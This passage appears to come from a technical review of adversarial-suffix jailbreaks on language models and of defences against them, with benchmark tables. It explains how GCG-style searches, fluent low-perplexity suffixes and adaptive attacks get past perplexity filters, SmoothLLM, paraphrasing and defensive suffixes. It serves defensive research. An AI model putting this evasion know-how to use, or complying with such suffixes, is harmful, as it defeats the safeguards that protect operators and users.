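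In the chat models, the representations of a natural prompt and its gibberish counterpart started out similar, moved apart in the middle layers and became similar again in the last few. The similarity in the last layers is partly a result of the method, since the search chose strings that lead to similar output. None of these prompts was a jailbreak, so the findings may not apply fully to adversarial suffixes.

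Cherepanova and Zou also compared harmful with harmless targets. The table shows how often the model wrote the exact sentence.

| Model | Wikipedia | News titles | Company emails | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 66% | 40% | 35% | 81% |
| Vicuna-13B | 71% | 44% | 35% | 77% |
| Llama-2-7B | 40% | 29% | 20% | 55% |
| Llama-2-13B | 30% | 13% | 13% | 42% |

The toxic AdvBench sentences were the easiest to produce on all four models. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that safety training does not extend to input so unlike ordinary language. But the Wikipedia and AdvBench sentences were also more predictable to the models than the other sets, and predictable targets seem easier to reach. The search succeeded less than 3% of the time when the target was a string of random tokens. Safety training did not prevent the toxic sentences, but these results can't show whether it made them harder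 to produce.

### Suffixes that set the format of an answer

Zhao and colleagues propose a more specific explanation for some suffixes, which is that they act as instructions about the form of the answer. To test this, they tried to make adversarial suffixes from harmless data. They took 1,000 harmless requests and had a model rewrite the answers either as poems or as numbered points. They then searched for one suffix per format that would make a model answer any request that way. The search used no harmful requests or answers. GPT-4-turbo judged the results for suffixes made of real tokens:

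| Model and format | Harmless requests answered in that format | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, poem | 88.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, numbered points | 87.0% | 67.8% |
| Mistral 7B, poem | 77.0% | 66.8% |
| Mistral 7B, numbered points | 88.4% | 88.3% |

Both suffixes changed the format of Llama 2's answers to harmless requests, but only the one for numbered points also got it to answer harmful ones. A strong effect on style is therefore not enough to cause a jailbreak. Numbered points may work for the same reason as the lone space described earlier, since a list is hard to turn into a refusal. Mistral is a less informative test because it answers some harmful requests without any suffix.

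The format also had this effect without a suffix. Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on the rewritten answers. The copy trained on numbered points complied with 80.4% of harmful requests, compared with 14.2% for the copy trained on poems and 20.2% for one trained on ordinary harmless answers. This makes it more likely that the format itself weakens refusals, rather than some accidental property of the suffix tokens.

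Zhao and colleagues then searched for suffixes using 1,000 harmful requests with harmful answers, and appended the results to harmless requests to see what the model would write. One suffix made Llama 2 answer 78.6% of harmless requests in bullet points, and it also jailbroke the model on 77.8% of harmful ones. Of two others, which were soft prompts rather than real tokens, one led to answers in the style of a BASIC program and the other to answers that kept repeating themselves.

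The researchers picked these examples by reading the answers, and many other suffixes had no visible effect on style. Those suffixes may carry a feature that people don't recognise, or none at all. The format explanation is well supported for some suffixes but does not cover adversarial suffixes in general. A tester can easily check a particular suffix by adding it to a few dozen harmless requests and looking for a common pattern in the answers.

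### Strings with no request at all

An adversarial suffix normally follows a request for what the attacker wants. Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the request and left only a string of 100 optimised tokens. They call the search for such a string junking. With the soup company's chatbot, the attacker would look for a gibberish message that never mentions soup but makes the chatbot begin its reply with "Sure, here is the soup recipe". This target prefix supplies the subject, so once the model has written the prefix, the rest of the answer can follow.

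The researchers used a deliberately simple random search that goes through the positions in order and tries five random tokens at each. They ran it for up to 100,000 evaluations on each of 50 AdvBench targets.

| Model | Success rate | Average evaluations before success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 52% | 49,182 |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 33,536 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64% | 38,229 |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | 18,272 |

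These rates are probably too high. A model judge scored the answers produced throughout each search, and the search counted as a success if even one answer got top marks for both harmfulness and relevance. Because a search could run for 20,000 steps, even a judge that rarely made mistakes could count a failed search as a success. But the final strings usually made the model begin its answer with something very close to the target, which the researchers could check without a judge.

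Junking took far more evaluations and longer strings than suffix attacks. Rando and Vaiter conclude that a meaningful request makes the search much easier. But their main comparison is with an earlier random search that used a long handwritten prompt as well as a request, so the difference reflects the effect of both. A direct test would run the same search with and without the request and change nothing else.

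Rando and Vaiter describe the strings as natural backdoors, hidden triggers that arose during training without anyone planting them. Their evidence is that a very simple search finds the strings and that the models assign them extremely low probability. Neither fact shows that training created a trigger for harmful behaviour in particular. A search that doesn't constrain perplexity tends to find improbable strings anyway, and 100 free tokens allow an enormous number of possible strings. Cherepanova and Zou also found gibberish that makes models write sentences from Wikipedia, so strings of this kind are not specific to harmful text.

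## Appending a suffix as a defence

An operator can find a defensive suffix with the same kind of search that attackers use, looking for one that makes the model begin its reply with words such as "I'm sorry" even when the user's message contains a jailbreak. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) introduced a defence of this kind, RPO, in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*. They reported success rates near zero for several attacks, but other researchers later tested RPO and broke it almost every time.

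### Searching for a refusal under attack

Models already refuse most plain harmful requests, so a defensive suffix has to work on requests that include a jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues therefore put the attacker inside the search, which solves two nested problems:

strongest attack = the jailbreak with the lowest −ln P(compliance | jailbroken request + suffix)

best suffix = the suffix with the lowest −ln P(refusal | request under the strongest attack + suffix)

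Suppose the soup company's chatbot already has a defensive suffix, and the operator knows three ways to ask for the secret recipe:

| Jailbreak | Probability of "Sure, here is the soup recipe" | Attack's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Role play | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| Request rewritten in friendlier words | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Adversarial suffix | 0.20 | 1.61 |

The rewritten request has the lowest loss, so the search works on that request. If the chatbot refuses it 40% of the time, the refusal loss is −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. Changing one token of the defensive suffix might raise the refusal rate to 60% and lower the loss to 0.51. After enough changes, role play could become the strongest attack, so the search has to compare the jailbreaks again from time to time.

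Zhou and colleagues ran this search for 500 steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 25 AdvBench requests and three jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were GCG, PAIR and a handwritten prompt in which the model plays an amoral character. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request in natural language, reads the answer and tries again. Every 50 steps, the researchers generated new GCG and PAIR attacks with the current defensive suffix in place and chose the strongest jailbreak for each request. Between these selections, they improved the 20-token suffix with GCG's update, using shortlists of 256 tokens and testing 64 swaps per step.

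The "worst case" in this search is only the worst of three attacks, and GCG ran for a limited number of steps each time. Zhou and colleagues also give a proof that RPO improves robustness to attacks outside the search. However, the proof compares the defended model under the old attacks with the undefended model under the new one, and omits the case that matters, the defended model under the new attack. The guaranteed improvement therefore grows as the new attack gets stronger, although Zhou and colleagues say that a stronger attack may weaken the defence.

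### The defender's advantages

The operator can put the suffix after everything the user has written, and the user cannot add anything after it. To test how much this position matters, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, developed three defensive prompts to go after the request and three to go before it, then ran GCG against Llama 2 with each one. GCG succeeded on 12% to 19% of requests when the defence came last and on 54% to 59% when it came first. The difference is large and consistent, but it comes from one model and one type of defence.

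The defender also starts with a model that already tends to refuse, so the search only has to restore that tendency after the jailbreak has weakened it. Zhou and colleagues say this is why finding an RPO suffix takes about an eighth of the computation of finding a GCG suffix. But they also tested an eighth as many swaps per step (64 instead of 512), which could explain the difference by itself.

The attacker also has an advantage, because they can search for a separate jailbreak for each request, while the operator needs one suffix that works for every user and does not worsen the answers to harmless requests. The attacker can also search after the operator has chosen the suffix.

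### RPO's reported results

Zhou and colleagues tested the suffix on 100 requests from JailbreakBench. Each cell shows the attack success rate without and with RPO.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 82% → 16% | 4% → 0% | 76% → 6% | 50% → 6% |
| GCG | 58% → 0% | 2% → 0% | 34% → 0% | 1% → 0% |
| Role play | 79% → 70% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

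The fall from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 is far too large to be chance, and it shows that a suffix found on Llama 2 can help protect a different company's model. But a simpler defence, which puts a few example conversations in the prompt, reduced the same rate to 10%, so RPO's advantage could be due to chance.

Many of the other cells left little room for improvement. The abstract gives a 0% attack success rate on Llama 2 as a main result, but the three attacks had succeeded on only 4%, 2% and 0% of requests without any defence. On GPT-4, GCG succeeded on just one fewer request with the defence.

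RPO hardly stopped the role-play prompt on Vicuna, even though the search for the suffix had included that prompt. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna has too little safety training for the suffix to build on. Running the search on Llama 2 may also have contributed, because the role-play prompt never worked on that model, so the search had little to correct.

RPO was much less effective on HarmBench, which has 400 requests on a wider range of subjects. Averaged over six attacks, the attack success rate on GPT-4 fell from 19.2% to 15.7%. Most of this drop came from GCG, whose success rate fell from 22.3% to 9.0%, while the average for the other five attacks fell only from 18.6% to 17.0%. RPO did better on Vicuna, where the six-attack average fell from 48.0% to 29.6%, and on GPT-3.5, where it fell from 27.2% to 18.5%.

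Zhou and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to unfamiliar attacks and requests. Unfamiliar attacks cannot explain the result for PAIR, which was part of the search. PAIR's success rate on GPT-4 fell by 44 points on JailbreakBench but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench. The requests, the ready-made attack prompts and possibly the judge all differed, and the experiment does not separate their effects. An operator could not safely assume that the JailbreakBench result would hold for real traffic.

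The suffix also makes some answers worse. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation scored out of ten, Vicuna fell from 6.57 to 5.96 and GPT-3.5 from 8.32 to 7.81. GPT-4 lost 0.12 points and Llama 2 lost 0.13. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most two percentage points. Zhou and colleagues found no unnecessary refusals, but the model sometimes mentioned the suffix. When a user asked why cats rub against people's legs, the model answered but added that the message seemed to end with a typing error.

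This happened mainly with short questions, and strong attacks tend to be long, so Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer requests. An attacker who knew the cut-off could try to write a jailbreak short enough to avoid the suffix.

### The defence under stronger attacks

The attack prompts in these tests came with the benchmarks, so nobody had designed them to defeat RPO. *AlcaTRAz*, a 2026 paper on another defence that alters the prompt, calls this kind of attacker "defense-unaware". It also tests only fixed attacks, and explicitly makes no claim of robustness against an attacker who knows the defence's rule and optimises against it.

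Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences in 2025, including RPO, and ran their attacks with RPO in place. On HarmBench requests, the gradient attack had a success rate of 96% and the reinforcement learning attack had a success rate of 98%. The gradient attack was the original GCG, so breaking RPO did not require a new kind of search.

In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model wrote a prompt, received the defended model's answer and a score, and revised the prompt over five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions for each request, and training on the scores improved its attacks. It also received the methods section of the RPO paper. One successful prompt was an ordinary paragraph asking for background material for a spy thriller. The score came partly from the HarmBench classifier, which the attacking model might learn to fool, but the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

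The results do not name the base model or give the attack's success rate without the defence. They therefore show that RPO does not stop a determined attacker, but not how much harder it makes the attack. The 96% success rate could mean that the suffix had little effect, if GCG already breaks the base model almost every time, or that the attack was much stronger than earlier ones, if the model is more resistant.

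Xiong and colleagues had already tested RPO's released suffix on Llama 2 with 100 AdvBench requests. GCG suffixes made for the undefended model succeeded 55% of the time without RPO and 19% with it. But when GCG optimised its suffixes with RPO's in place, they succeeded 92% of the time, more often than ordinary GCG suffixes did against the undefended model.

This figure may overstate RPO's weakness. Xiong and colleagues were promoting a competing defence, and their judge only matched phrases, so it could have counted confused answers to the gibberish as jailbreaks. But Nasr and colleagues, using different requests and manual checks, also found that GCG could break RPO nearly every time.

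### Why RPO's own adaptive test missed this

Zhou and colleagues ran an adaptive test in which GCG searched for a separate suffix for each request with RPO's suffix in place, using 500 steps and batches of 512. It succeeded on 1% of requests to Vicuna and none to Llama 2. PAIR, also run against the defended model, reached 20% on Vicuna, up from 16%, and 0% on Llama 2.

The undefended rates suggest that the test was too weak. GCG succeeded 58% of the time on Vicuna-13B and only 2% on Llama 2, whereas Zou and colleagues had reached 99% on Vicuna-7B and 56% on Llama 2 with the same number of steps and the same batch size. The undefended rates are the same as in the main experiment, which used ready-made prompts, so they do not show how well the new GCG search would have worked without RPO. Running that search on the undefended models would have provided a control.

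A weak search is a more likely cause of the zero success rate on Llama 2 than the judge alone, though the judge may have missed some successes. Zhou and colleagues used Llama Guard to judge their JailbreakBench results, and it missed 61% of jailbreaks in the comparison by Chao and colleagues. At that error rate, a true success rate of 92% would still have appeared as about 36%.

PAIR was more limited in how it could learn than the reinforcement-learning attack, because the model that wrote its prompts could use what it had seen in one conversation but did not train on its successes. It ran 30 separate conversations per request, each with at most three rounds. Zhou and colleagues report that PAIR often got answers that sounded willing but were harmless or irrelevant. This may be because the defence was good or because the attack stopped too early.

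### A prefix trained on harmless requests too

RPO's search uses only harmful requests, so nothing in its objective rewards useful answers to harmless ones. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, added this to the loss:

total loss = α × loss on helpful answers to harmless requests + (1 − α) × loss on refusals of harmful ones

Suppose α is 0.5 and the search for the soup company's chatbot has found two candidate prompts:

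| Candidate | Refusal loss | Helpful-answer loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 3.0 | 1.60 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

A search based only on refusals would choose the first candidate, which makes the refusal target 82% likely but the helpful answer 5% likely. The combined loss is lower for the second, which makes them 61% and 37% likely, respectively.

Prompt Adversarial Tuning puts a defensive prefix of 15 gibberish tokens before the user's request. The search alternates between improving a 20-token adversarial suffix and this prefix, using GCG's update for both. It used 25 harmful requests and harmless ones from a set of 100 questions that people typed into a search engine. Making the prefix longer, or giving more weight to refusals, lowered attack success but tended to hurt general ability.

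The suffix reduced the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 32.6% to 0.8% on Llama 2. A handwritten reminder to be responsible reduced the Llama 2 rate to 1.4%, so searching for a suffix added little there. On Vicuna, each attack's success rate was exactly the same with the reminder as with no defence. This is odd, because the same reminder cut GCG's success rate on GPT-3.5 from 92% to 10%, and it makes the Vicuna baseline hard to trust.

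Training on harmless requests did not consistently preserve the quality of answers better than RPO did. Vicuna-7B's MT-Bench score rose from 6.55 to 6.68, and GPT-3.5 lost 0.33 points, less than the 0.51 it lost under RPO. But GPT-4 lost 0.55 points, more than the 0.12 it lost under RPO.

Mo and colleagues argue that full robustness to an attacker who knows everything is unrealistic, and that a defence should aim to resist attackers who cannot see it. In their own adaptive test, however, GCG's success rate on Vicuna rose from 1% to 23%, and PAIR's from 1% to 21%. The PAIR result matters for their argument because PAIR requires only the chatbot's answers, so a user who cannot see the prefix could run it against the defended service.

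### A suffix people can read

Xiong and colleagues wanted a defence that an operator could read and check. Their method, Defensive Prompt Patch, starts with a handwritten instruction and has GPT-4 produce variations. A genetic search replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between candidates and has GPT-4 revise some of the candidates. It keeps those that best combine refusals of jailbreaks with helpful answers to harmless requests. The resulting suffix for Llama 2 had a perplexity of 57 when measured with GPT-4, compared with 8,781 for RPO's.

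An operator can see that a readable suffix contains nothing dangerous, but may still struggle to say why it prevents jailbreaks. For example, the suffix for Llama 2 is a polite request for a thorough answer to the user's question, with no mention of safety. The one for Mistral-7B is an instruction to begin with "I'm sorry" if the question is about "defective components".

Appending the suffix cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 51.5% to 3.8% on Llama 2 and from 98.5% to 2.0% on Mistral. The rate at which a judge preferred the model's answers to those of a reference model rose from 81.4% to 83.0% for Llama 2 but fell from 90.3% to 75.1% for Mistral.

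Adaptive attacks succeeded much more often, averaging 15.9% on Llama 2 and 46.9% on Mistral. PAIR alone succeeded on 84% of requests to Mistral. These figures may be too low, because the list of refusal phrases for PAIR includes "I'm sorry", which the suffix instructs Mistral to use. An answer that apologised and then gave the harmful information would not have counted as a jailbreak.

### Learned embeddings at the start

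A defensive prompt can consist of trained embeddings instead of real tokens. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a soft prompt of five embeddings to go before the entire input. The embeddings' values were more than 100 times larger than those of ordinary tokens, so probably no typed text could have the same effect. The model's developer would release the embeddings with the model, and each operator could choose whether to use them.

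DefensiveTokens protect against prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues trained the tokens on 51,000 ordinary tasks, half of which had an extra instruction hidden in their data. The training target was always the undefended model's answer to the original task, which helped preserve the model's usual style. With the tokens in place, handwritten injections in the largest benchmark succeeded 0.24% of the time on average across four open models.

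GCG was much harder to stop. In a separate test, it searched for a suffix to add to an instruction to print one word, with full access to the defensive embeddings. The embeddings reduced its average success rate from 95.2% to 48.8%, with rates for individual models ranging from 24.6% to 73.6%. A handwritten reminder to ignore instructions in the data did not help, and GCG's average success rate with it was 97.9%. The embeddings barely changed how often a judge preferred the models' answers, which averaged 29.8% without them and 29.7% with them.

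Llama 3.1 won 28.5% of comparisons when the five embeddings were at the start, but only 5.1% when they were at the end. Handwritten injections almost never succeeded in either position, so a test that measured only attacks would have missed the drop in win rate. Chen and colleagues suggest that the first position gives the embeddings more control over the output. Defensive Prompt Patch worked better in the last position, possibly because a short sentence affects a model differently from a set of very large embeddings.

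### Comparing the four designs

| Defence | Form and position | Readable | Access needed to make it | Adaptive GCG success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | 20 tokens after the request | No | Gradients from an open model | 0–1% in its designers' test; 92% and 96% in others |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | 15 tokens before the request | No | Gradients from an open model | 12% on Llama 2, 23% on Vicuna |
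| Defensive Prompt Patch | A sentence after the request | Yes | Token probabilities and a model that rewrites text | 12% on Llama 2, 39% on Mistral |
| DefensiveTokens | 5 embeddings before everything | No | Gradients from the protected model | 49% on average, for prompt injection |

An operator can add any of the three text prompts to a closed model, but only someone who can feed embeddings to the model can use DefensiveTokens. All four add very little to the computation needed to run the model.

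The results in the last column cannot be used to rank the defences, because the models, requests and judges differ. Some results also come from a defence's designers and others from outsiders. RPO had the best result of the four in its designers' test and the worst in tests by others. The other three have been tested only by the people who proposed them, so a stronger attack may well succeed more often against them than these figures show.

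### Whether filler protects

A defensive suffix might work because the search found the right tokens, or because any extra text disturbs the attack. These four papers mainly compare their methods with no defence and with other defences, rather than with random tokens of the same length in the same position, so they don't show whether unoptimised filler protects a model. Chen and colleagues initialised one version of their embeddings from a space, but then trained it, so it was no longer filler.

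Some findings described earlier suggest that filler could protect a model against fixed attacks. Changing a single token broke most of the gibberish prompts that Cherepanova and Zou tested, so adding 20 tokens after an adversarial suffix might also break it. The polite sentence that protected Llama 2 contains no safety instruction, so meaningless filler might work too. But filler can also do harm, since added spaces and end markers made several models more likely to comply. An attacker who can query the defended model can also search for an attack that works with the filler in place.

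Testers could settle this with the random-suffix control described earlier, replacing the defensive suffix with random filler. They should compare the two versions against ready-made attacks, then run a new GCG search against each. An optimised suffix that does no better than filler against ready-made attacks might still be harder to defeat with a new search.

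## Filtering out or scrambling suffixes

An operator can also examine or alter the user's message before the model answers it. Most such defences exploit two weaknesses of the strings that GCG and similar searches find. The strings are very improbable as text, so a program can detect them, and a small change often stops them from working.

### Measuring how improbable a prompt is

A perplexity filter rejects a prompt if its perplexity, as computed by a language model, exceeds a threshold. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log probability per token, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 5% has a negative log probability of about 3 nats, and one with a probability of 0.012% has about 9.

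Suppose someone sends the soup company's chatbot a request whose tokens average 3 nats, followed by a 20-token suffix that averages 9. A whole-prompt filter averages over all the tokens. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and uses the highest score.

| Prompt | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest window |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ordinary tokens | 20 | 20 |
| 20 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 403 | 8,100 |
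| 200 ordinary tokens and the suffix | 35 | 8,100 |

With a threshold of 100, the whole-prompt filter would catch the suffix after a short request but miss it after a long one. The windowed filter would catch it in both cases. But a short window also reacts to any improbable stretch in a harmless prompt, such as a web address.

### Detection and false alarms

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested two perplexity filters on 20-token GCG suffixes with five open chat models. One filter scored the whole prompt, and the other scored it in windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity of any AdvBench request without a suffix. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts on one model and none on the others, while the windowed filter caught every attacked prompt.

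These thresholds also blocked harmless prompts. On a set of ordinary instructions, the whole-prompt filter rejected 6.3% on average and the windowed filter 8.9%. The rate depended heavily on which model computed the perplexity, ranging from 2.5% to 16.2% for the windowed filter. Jain and colleagues consider dropping about one harmless prompt in ten untenable. Alon and Kamfonas studied perplexity filters in the same year and also found many false positives, according to the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024). They therefore trained a classifier on both perplexity and prompt length (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, *Breaking the Assumptions*, 2026).

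Google had mixed results when it tested a perplexity filter on Gemini 1.5 (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*). The paper covers instructions planted in emails and calendar entries, so its success rates don't apply directly to jailbreaks. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless emails, the filter detected about 70% of the attacks from a search that produces random-looking tokens, and none from two methods that write natural language. Of the window sizes compared, 20 tokens gave the best balance between detection and false alarms.

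The harmless emails in those tests were spam, so the 1% rate may not hold for other text. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics often have high perplexity, and that a single threshold may not suit every subject. Languages that are rare in the scoring model's training data probably have the same problem. An operator should therefore measure false positives separately for each kind of text users send.

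On Gemini 2.0 with the filter, the best attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the attackers had not designed it to evade the filter. The random-token search succeeded 68% of the time when run against the filtered model, even though the filter should catch this kind of attack.

### Suffixes that pass the filter

GCG itself has difficulty producing probable text. Jain and colleagues added a term to its loss that rewards low perplexity:

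total loss = (1 − α) × loss on the target + α × loss on the prompt's own text

With α at 0.1, almost every attack passed the whole-prompt filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. The attack also became weaker, with a success rate before filtering of 32% for 20-token suffixes and 52% for ten-token ones. The shorter suffixes also passed the windowed filter more often. Jain and colleagues thought the filter worked because the search methods of 2023 were weak, and warned that this might change.

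Later methods have found suffixes that are both effective and probable. *Logit-Gap Steering* (Li and Liu, 2025) searches only tokens to which the model assigns fairly high probability, and many of the resulting suffixes read like fragments of a polite reply. Li and Liu tested them on 13 open models with a whole-prompt filter and a threshold of 1,000, a value from Alon and Kamfonas's work. Each method had eight suffixes per request, followed by a short compliant opening such as "Sure, here's". A request counted as broken if any of the eight worked.

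| Suffixes | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 54.4% | 52.7% |
| GCG | 64.7% | 1.0% |
| Low-perplexity search | 76.9% | 76.0% |

The filter nearly eliminated the GCG successes but hardly affected the other two. The random characters passed because their average perplexity was 871, far below the tens of thousands typical of GCG suffixes. The scoring model also matters, since GCG's success rate with the filter rose to 13.9% when GPT-2 computed the perplexity.

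A windowed filter would probably catch more of the random strings, but a polite phrase contains no improbable stretch. *LatentBreak* (2025) reports that a filter with ten-token windows cut the success of GCG and several other attacks to nearly zero. The filter was much less effective against an attack that replaces words in the request with fluent alternatives instead of adding a suffix. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 fluent jailbreaks from public sources and ran them on six open models. Their perplexity filter flagged none of the prompts in 3,000 records. They chose fluent prompts deliberately, so this result does not show how the filter would do on a mixture of attacks.

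Perplexity filters may be more useful against suffixes that people cannot see. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) describes suffixes made of invisible Unicode characters and suggests that a perplexity filter could catch them, but does not test one.

### Scrambling copies and taking a vote

Because the suffixes are fragile, a defender can also damage them without detecting them. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) started with GCG suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. They inserted random characters, swapped scattered characters for random ones, or replaced one continuous patch. Changing 10% of a suffix's characters cut the success rate below 1% for two of the three methods. These are insertion and patching according to the paper's text, but a figure caption gives the result for swapping.

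SmoothLLM turns this into a defence that does not need to know where the suffix is:

1. Make N copies of the whole prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Have a judge decide which answers are jailbreaks.
4. Return an answer that agrees with the majority.

If each copy independently stays jailbroken with probability p, an attack on five copies succeeds when at least three stay jailbroken:

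P(success) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With p = 0.1 this is 0.9%, so the vote makes a weak attack much weaker. With p = 0.6 it is 68%, so the vote helps the attacker. More copies improve the defence only if scrambling breaks the attack more than half the time.

With swapped characters and more than six copies, GCG's success rate fell below 1% on both models. With two copies and 10% of characters changed, it was between 13.9% and 39.8% on Vicuna, depending on the type of change. The attack wins this vote only if both copies stay jailbroken, so a single copy must have counted as jailbroken at least that often, far above the 1% for scrambled suffixes. One reason may be that a patch of changed characters can fall anywhere in the prompt and miss the suffix. Judge errors may also contribute. Robey and colleagues found that heavily scrambled prompts often produced complaints about unrelated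 words, which several judges count as a jailbreak.

SmoothLLM also comes with a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that an attack works until at least k characters of its suffix have changed and then always fails. Given k, one can calculate the chance that enough of the random changes fall inside the suffix. The average Llama 2 prompt in the experiment had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt would therefore change 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix, which would almost always break an attack with k = 5. But an operator cannot know k for a suffix that nobody has found yet, so the formula does not guarantee protection against new attacks.

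Fluent jailbreaks survive scrambling better than meaningless suffixes do, because a model can still understand a sentence with a few wrong letters. SmoothLLM halved the success rate of PAIR, which writes jailbreaks in natural language, on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In the audit by Pratap and colleagues, scrambling characters raised the success rate of fluent jailbreaks. The earlier experiments with altered requests also showed that random edits can weaken refusals.

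The defence needs N answers for every message and worsens answers to harmless prompts. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. The loss should be larger for code and formulas than for prose, since one wrong character can change their meaning. Robey and colleagues describe a version that answers the original prompt unless every copy is jailbroken, and report that it restores quality without losing robustness. As written, however, this rule would return the harmful answer whenever scrambling stopped a working attack in even one copy, so the description may be missing a step.

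### Paraphrasing

A paraphrasing defence has another language model rewrite the message, which usually drops a meaningless suffix and keeps the request. Jain and colleagues used GPT-3.5 for the rewriting:

| Model | GCG | GCG with paraphrasing | Plain request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed almost all of the suffix's effect. It helped little on Alpaca, which answers most harmful requests even without a suffix. The small improvement there came from GPT-3.5 sometimes refusing to paraphrase a harmful request.

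Paraphrasing lowered a score for answer quality by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca, and 15% on Guanaco. GPT-3.5 occasionally answered a harmless question instead of rewriting it, so the chatbot received the answer and just thanked the user. The researchers also limited each paraphrase to 100 tokens, so a long message would lose details. Code, equations and exact quotations are poorly suited to paraphrasing even when short, because their wording is part of the content. A paraphraser that handles a language poorly may change the meaning of messages in it.

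Paraphrasing is good at removing gibberish, but an instruction in plain language can survive it. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, paraphrasing cut the success rate of the random-token search from 99.4% to 0.8%, but that of TAP, which uses a language model to write and refine attacks, only from 87.8% to 36.4%. On Gemini 2.0, when the attacks were developed with the defence in place, the random-token search succeeded 4.8% of the time and TAP 95.2%. Paraphrasing also adds a delay, because the main model cannot start until the rewriting is finished. Google saw no loss of quality when it paraphrased emails before Gemini summarised them, but Shi and colleagues expect some loss for complicated prompts.

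Gibberish can also survive paraphrasing if the attacker has the paraphraser's weights. Jain and colleagues used GCG to find a string that made Llama 2, acting as the paraphraser, output a chosen ten-token adversarial prompt exactly. They showed this for one example and expect it to be much harder when the paraphraser is secret.

### Splitting the text into different tokens

Retokenisation leaves the text unchanged but cuts it into different tokens. Many tokenisers build tokens by merging small pieces into larger ones. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" might become "study" and "ing". A model can usually still read the result, but it no longer receives the exact token sequence the search found.

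Jain and colleagues got the best results by skipping 40% of the tokeniser's merges. This cut GCG's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco. Paraphrasing cut it much more on both models. On Vicuna, the unusual tokens also raised compliance with plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. They suggest that models learn to refuse normally tokenised requests and are less reliable when the tokens are unusual.

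Retokenisation lowered the rate at which a judge preferred Vicuna's answers to a reference model's from 54.4% to 47.6%. It also uses more tokens for the same text, which leaves less room for long documents. Unlike paraphrasing, it does not alter code or equations, although the model may read them less accurately. There is little reason to expect it to protect against fluent jailbreaks, because their effect does not depend on one exact token sequence.

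### Short suffixes made of ordinary words

*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that starts with a very short suffix and lengthens it only when necessary. The search samples answers from the model and aims for the most harmful relevant one, instead of a fixed target prefix. On Llama-3-8B, its suffixes averaged about three tokens, and many were ordinary phrases. The table compares it with GCG and with COLD-Attack, whose loss includes a term for fluency.

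| Attack on Llama-3-8B | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 42% | 0% | 2% | 12% |
| COLD-Attack | 35% | 26% | 1% | 4% |
| Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack | 100% | 87% | 99% | 98% |

COLD-Attack's suffixes often passed the perplexity filter but did not survive scrambling or paraphrasing, so making a suffix fluent does not necessarily make it robust. The new attack got past all three defences. Its success rates may be overestimated, because the scorer that judged the answers uses the same five criteria as the one that guided the search. Its advantage over GCG is still very large, and testing against GCG alone would have made all three defences look strong.

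### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes erase-and-check, a defence that uses a safety filter, a program that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful. This method does not depend on the suffix being improbable or fragile.

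Suppose an attacker adds a three-token suffix to a request for the secret soup recipe. After three deletions, the filter sees the plain request. This gives a simple guarantee:

if the filter flags request P, and the suffix has at most d tokens, then erase-and-check flags P + suffix

The guarantee holds for every suffix within the length limit, however the attacker found it and however much they know about the defence. The detection rate under attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the same requests without suffixes. With Llama 2 as the filter, this minimum was 92% on AdvBench. A small classifier called DistilBERT reached 100%, but Kumar and colleagues had trained it on AdvBench requests, so it may do worse on other kinds of request.

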